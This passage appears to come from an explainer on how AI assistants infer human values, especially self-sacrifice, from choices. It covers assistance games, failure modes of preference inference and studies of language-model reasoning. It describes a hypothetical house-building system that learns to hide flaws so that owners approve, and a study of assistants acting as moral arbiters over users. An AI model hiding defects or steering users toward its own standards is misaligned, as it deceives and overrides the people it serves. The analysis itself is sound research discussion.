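Another approach is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person knows the reward function, the system doesn't, and both try to maximise it. Because the person's reactions carry information about the reward function, the system can have a reason to let the person correct it or switch it off.

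This can work even if the person makes random slips or has slight biases. But the system interprets the person's behaviour as optimal, even when its own model of the world predicts that it won't be. Critics have described several ways this can go wrong.

In one example, a person wants to solve a puzzle but can't do it without a hint. The system assumes they could solve it if they wanted to, so when they give up, it infers that they don't want to solve it. If giving a hint carries any penalty, the system never offers one. A similar system might observe a woman giving up her job to look after her father because she doesn't know that he qualifies for free care. It would assume she had taken the free care into account, conclude that she wanted to leave work, and never mention the care to her.

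In another example, a system that builds houses can either build honestly, with an 80% chance of a flawless house, or hide any flaws so that the owner always approves. The system predicts that an owner who hates hidden flaws will notice them and reject the house. Real owners don't notice the flaws, so each approval makes the system more confident that they like being deceived. A donation service that hid the full cost on the last page could likewise mistake completed gifts for approval.

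A subtler problem is that when preferences are circular, what a system learns depends on which choices it offers. Suppose someone would rather keep 10 units than give them to a stranger, would rather give them to a stranger than to a cousin, and would rather give them to a cousin than keep them. A system that offers only one of these pairs infers a clear preference with high confidence, without detecting the cycle.

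### The case for intervening

The woman who leaves her job gives up her career for very little, because her father could have had the care anyway. An assistant that respected her decision and said nothing would serve her badly.

A sacrifice based on a false belief about its benefit may help nobody. If the stranger's account is closed and the 10 units disappear in fees, the giver loses the money and the stranger gets nothing. When the false belief is about the cost, someone may still benefit. The engineer who wrongly thinks her report on the faked safety test is anonymous may protect the public. The reason to tell her it isn't anonymous is that she is entitled to decide knowing the facts.

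In these cases, the assistant can correct the belief and leave the decision to the person. This is about as easy as asking a question, and a person who would have gone ahead anyway loses very little. A bystander who knows about a dangerous current should shout a warning to someone swimming out to a drowning child, even if there is no time to discuss it.

An assistant has options between helping and blocking. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who tells a robot to carry an overloaded crate. The robot can comply, refuse while expressing concern, or say that it can't lift the crate safely and offer to bring a dolly. An assistant could likewise suggest a smaller gift, a later date or a charity whose accounts it has checked.

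Stopping the act outright is easiest to defend when p is high, the loss would be permanent and the person can't understand a correction. Even then, the intervention should last only until they can answer, as when a doctor resuscitates a hunger striker who may have refused treatment under pressure.

### Helping one person and learning about everyone

An assistant may use its verdict both to help the person it is working with and to learn values that it will apply to other people, and the same verdict can be right for one purpose but wrong for the other.

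Suppose an assistant that can't ask handles 100 gifts, each with p = 0.7. It should help with all of them, because 0.7 is below the limit of 0.75. But about 70 of the gifts are mistakes. If the assistant's records list every completed gift as something the giver valued, most of the examples of generosity in those records will be errors, and a system trained on them will learn from those errors. The records should therefore keep each gift's probability separate from what the assistant did.

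A question that isn't worth asking for one giver's sake may be worth asking if the answer will shape advice to thousands of others. Since the person who answers bears the inconvenience, the assistant should say why it is asking and let them decline.

Even an accurate estimate of someone's altruism can be misused. Suppose a system correctly infers that Anna gives a stranger's gain half the weight of her own, and then uses Anna's weights to manage Cara's money. Giving away 10 of Cara's units so that a stranger gets 30 scores 15, and keeping them scores 10. The calculation favors giving the money away without accounting for whose money it is.

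Anna's gifts show only what she will give up herself, not that she would take anything from Cara. A person who donates a kidney would probably be horrified if a hospital took one from somebody else. One person's willingness to sacrifice their own interests doesn't give a system permission to sacrifice someone else's. The system would need Cara's agreement, and the average behavior of people like her is no substitute. The onion-soup study found that Latino participants shared more on average, but an assistant shouldn't give away more of a user's money because the user is Latino.

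People may be comfortable with software that gives on someone's behalf. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged a gift of 5 units the most appropriate whether a person or a language model acting for them made the decision. But they were judging what is appropriate in general, and Cara may want something else.

### What language-model assistants do

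OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, favours leaving such decisions to the user. OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. It also wants its models to clarify assumptions, which the engineer needs, and to work out what the user is trying to achieve and give critical feedback when appropriate.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had published a new constitution for its model Claude, which Claude uses during training to critique and revise its answers. Anthropic prefers broad principles to rules that a model follows mechanically, and keeps hard constraints for a few high-stakes behaviours. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* (thezvi) paraphrases one passage as a warning against being needlessly preachy, paternalistic or condescending, and against helping with real harm. Broad principles suit self-sacrifice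 because a fixed rule against giving away rent money would stop both the person who misread the form and the person who had thought it through.

Models' behavior is less consistent. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested assistants on simulated requests to see, among other things, whether they asked clarifying questions and left important decisions to the user. It found low to moderate support for users' agency, with large differences between developers. More capable models did not consistently do better.

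*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, reports more worrying cases, in which an assistant acted as a moral arbiter on matters such as spending, careers and dating. It told users what they "should" and "must" do, and they often replied "you're right" and adopted its standards. If an assistant has spent a hundred messages telling someone that a sacrifice is foolish, their agreement is poor evidence that the sacrifice was a mistake.

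*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested several models from 2024 by asking them to predict people's choices in 9,831 problems involving gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were closer to what humans had done.

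They then tested whether models could infer preferences from choices. Models compared 47 choices among bundles of sweets, or of electric shocks, and judged which gave the strongest evidence of a preference for a particular item. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, so a model that agrees closely with human observers can share their mistake.

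For a gift, this assumption would tend to make p too low if rational people in the model can care about others, and too high if they maximise their own money, as in the gambles.

Later studies used games in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as two thirds, wins. Perfectly rational players who expect the same of everyone else would all guess 0. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) found that models treated their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) found that 21 of 28 models guessed lower against other AI systems than against people, typically 0 against AI and 20 against people.

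These results are compatible. People usually guess between about 22 and 33, and if their guesses average 30, the winning guess is 20. A model that guesses 20 against people may simply be playing well, so Kim's result is weak evidence that models look down on human judgment.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives a more direct warning. Researchers told ChatGPT-4o that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency, "Tenits", over 26 of another, "Tanas". The model inferred every time that people preferred Tenits, although the larger number was enough to explain the choice. A model that reasons this way may infer from a donation form that anyone who ticked "give" wanted to give.

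Several studies measure how generous language models themselves are. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models gave away more than people do in the dictator game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of instructions that differ in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. Neither paper shows how a model interprets someone else's gift.

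No study seems to test directly whether language models read human self-sacrifice as a value or an error. Researchers could start with the gift of 10 units and write versions in which the giver has misread the form, made a promise, given in to a friend or thought about it for a month. They would then ask the model for p in each version and check, as with human labellers, whether changing only the cause changed its answer.
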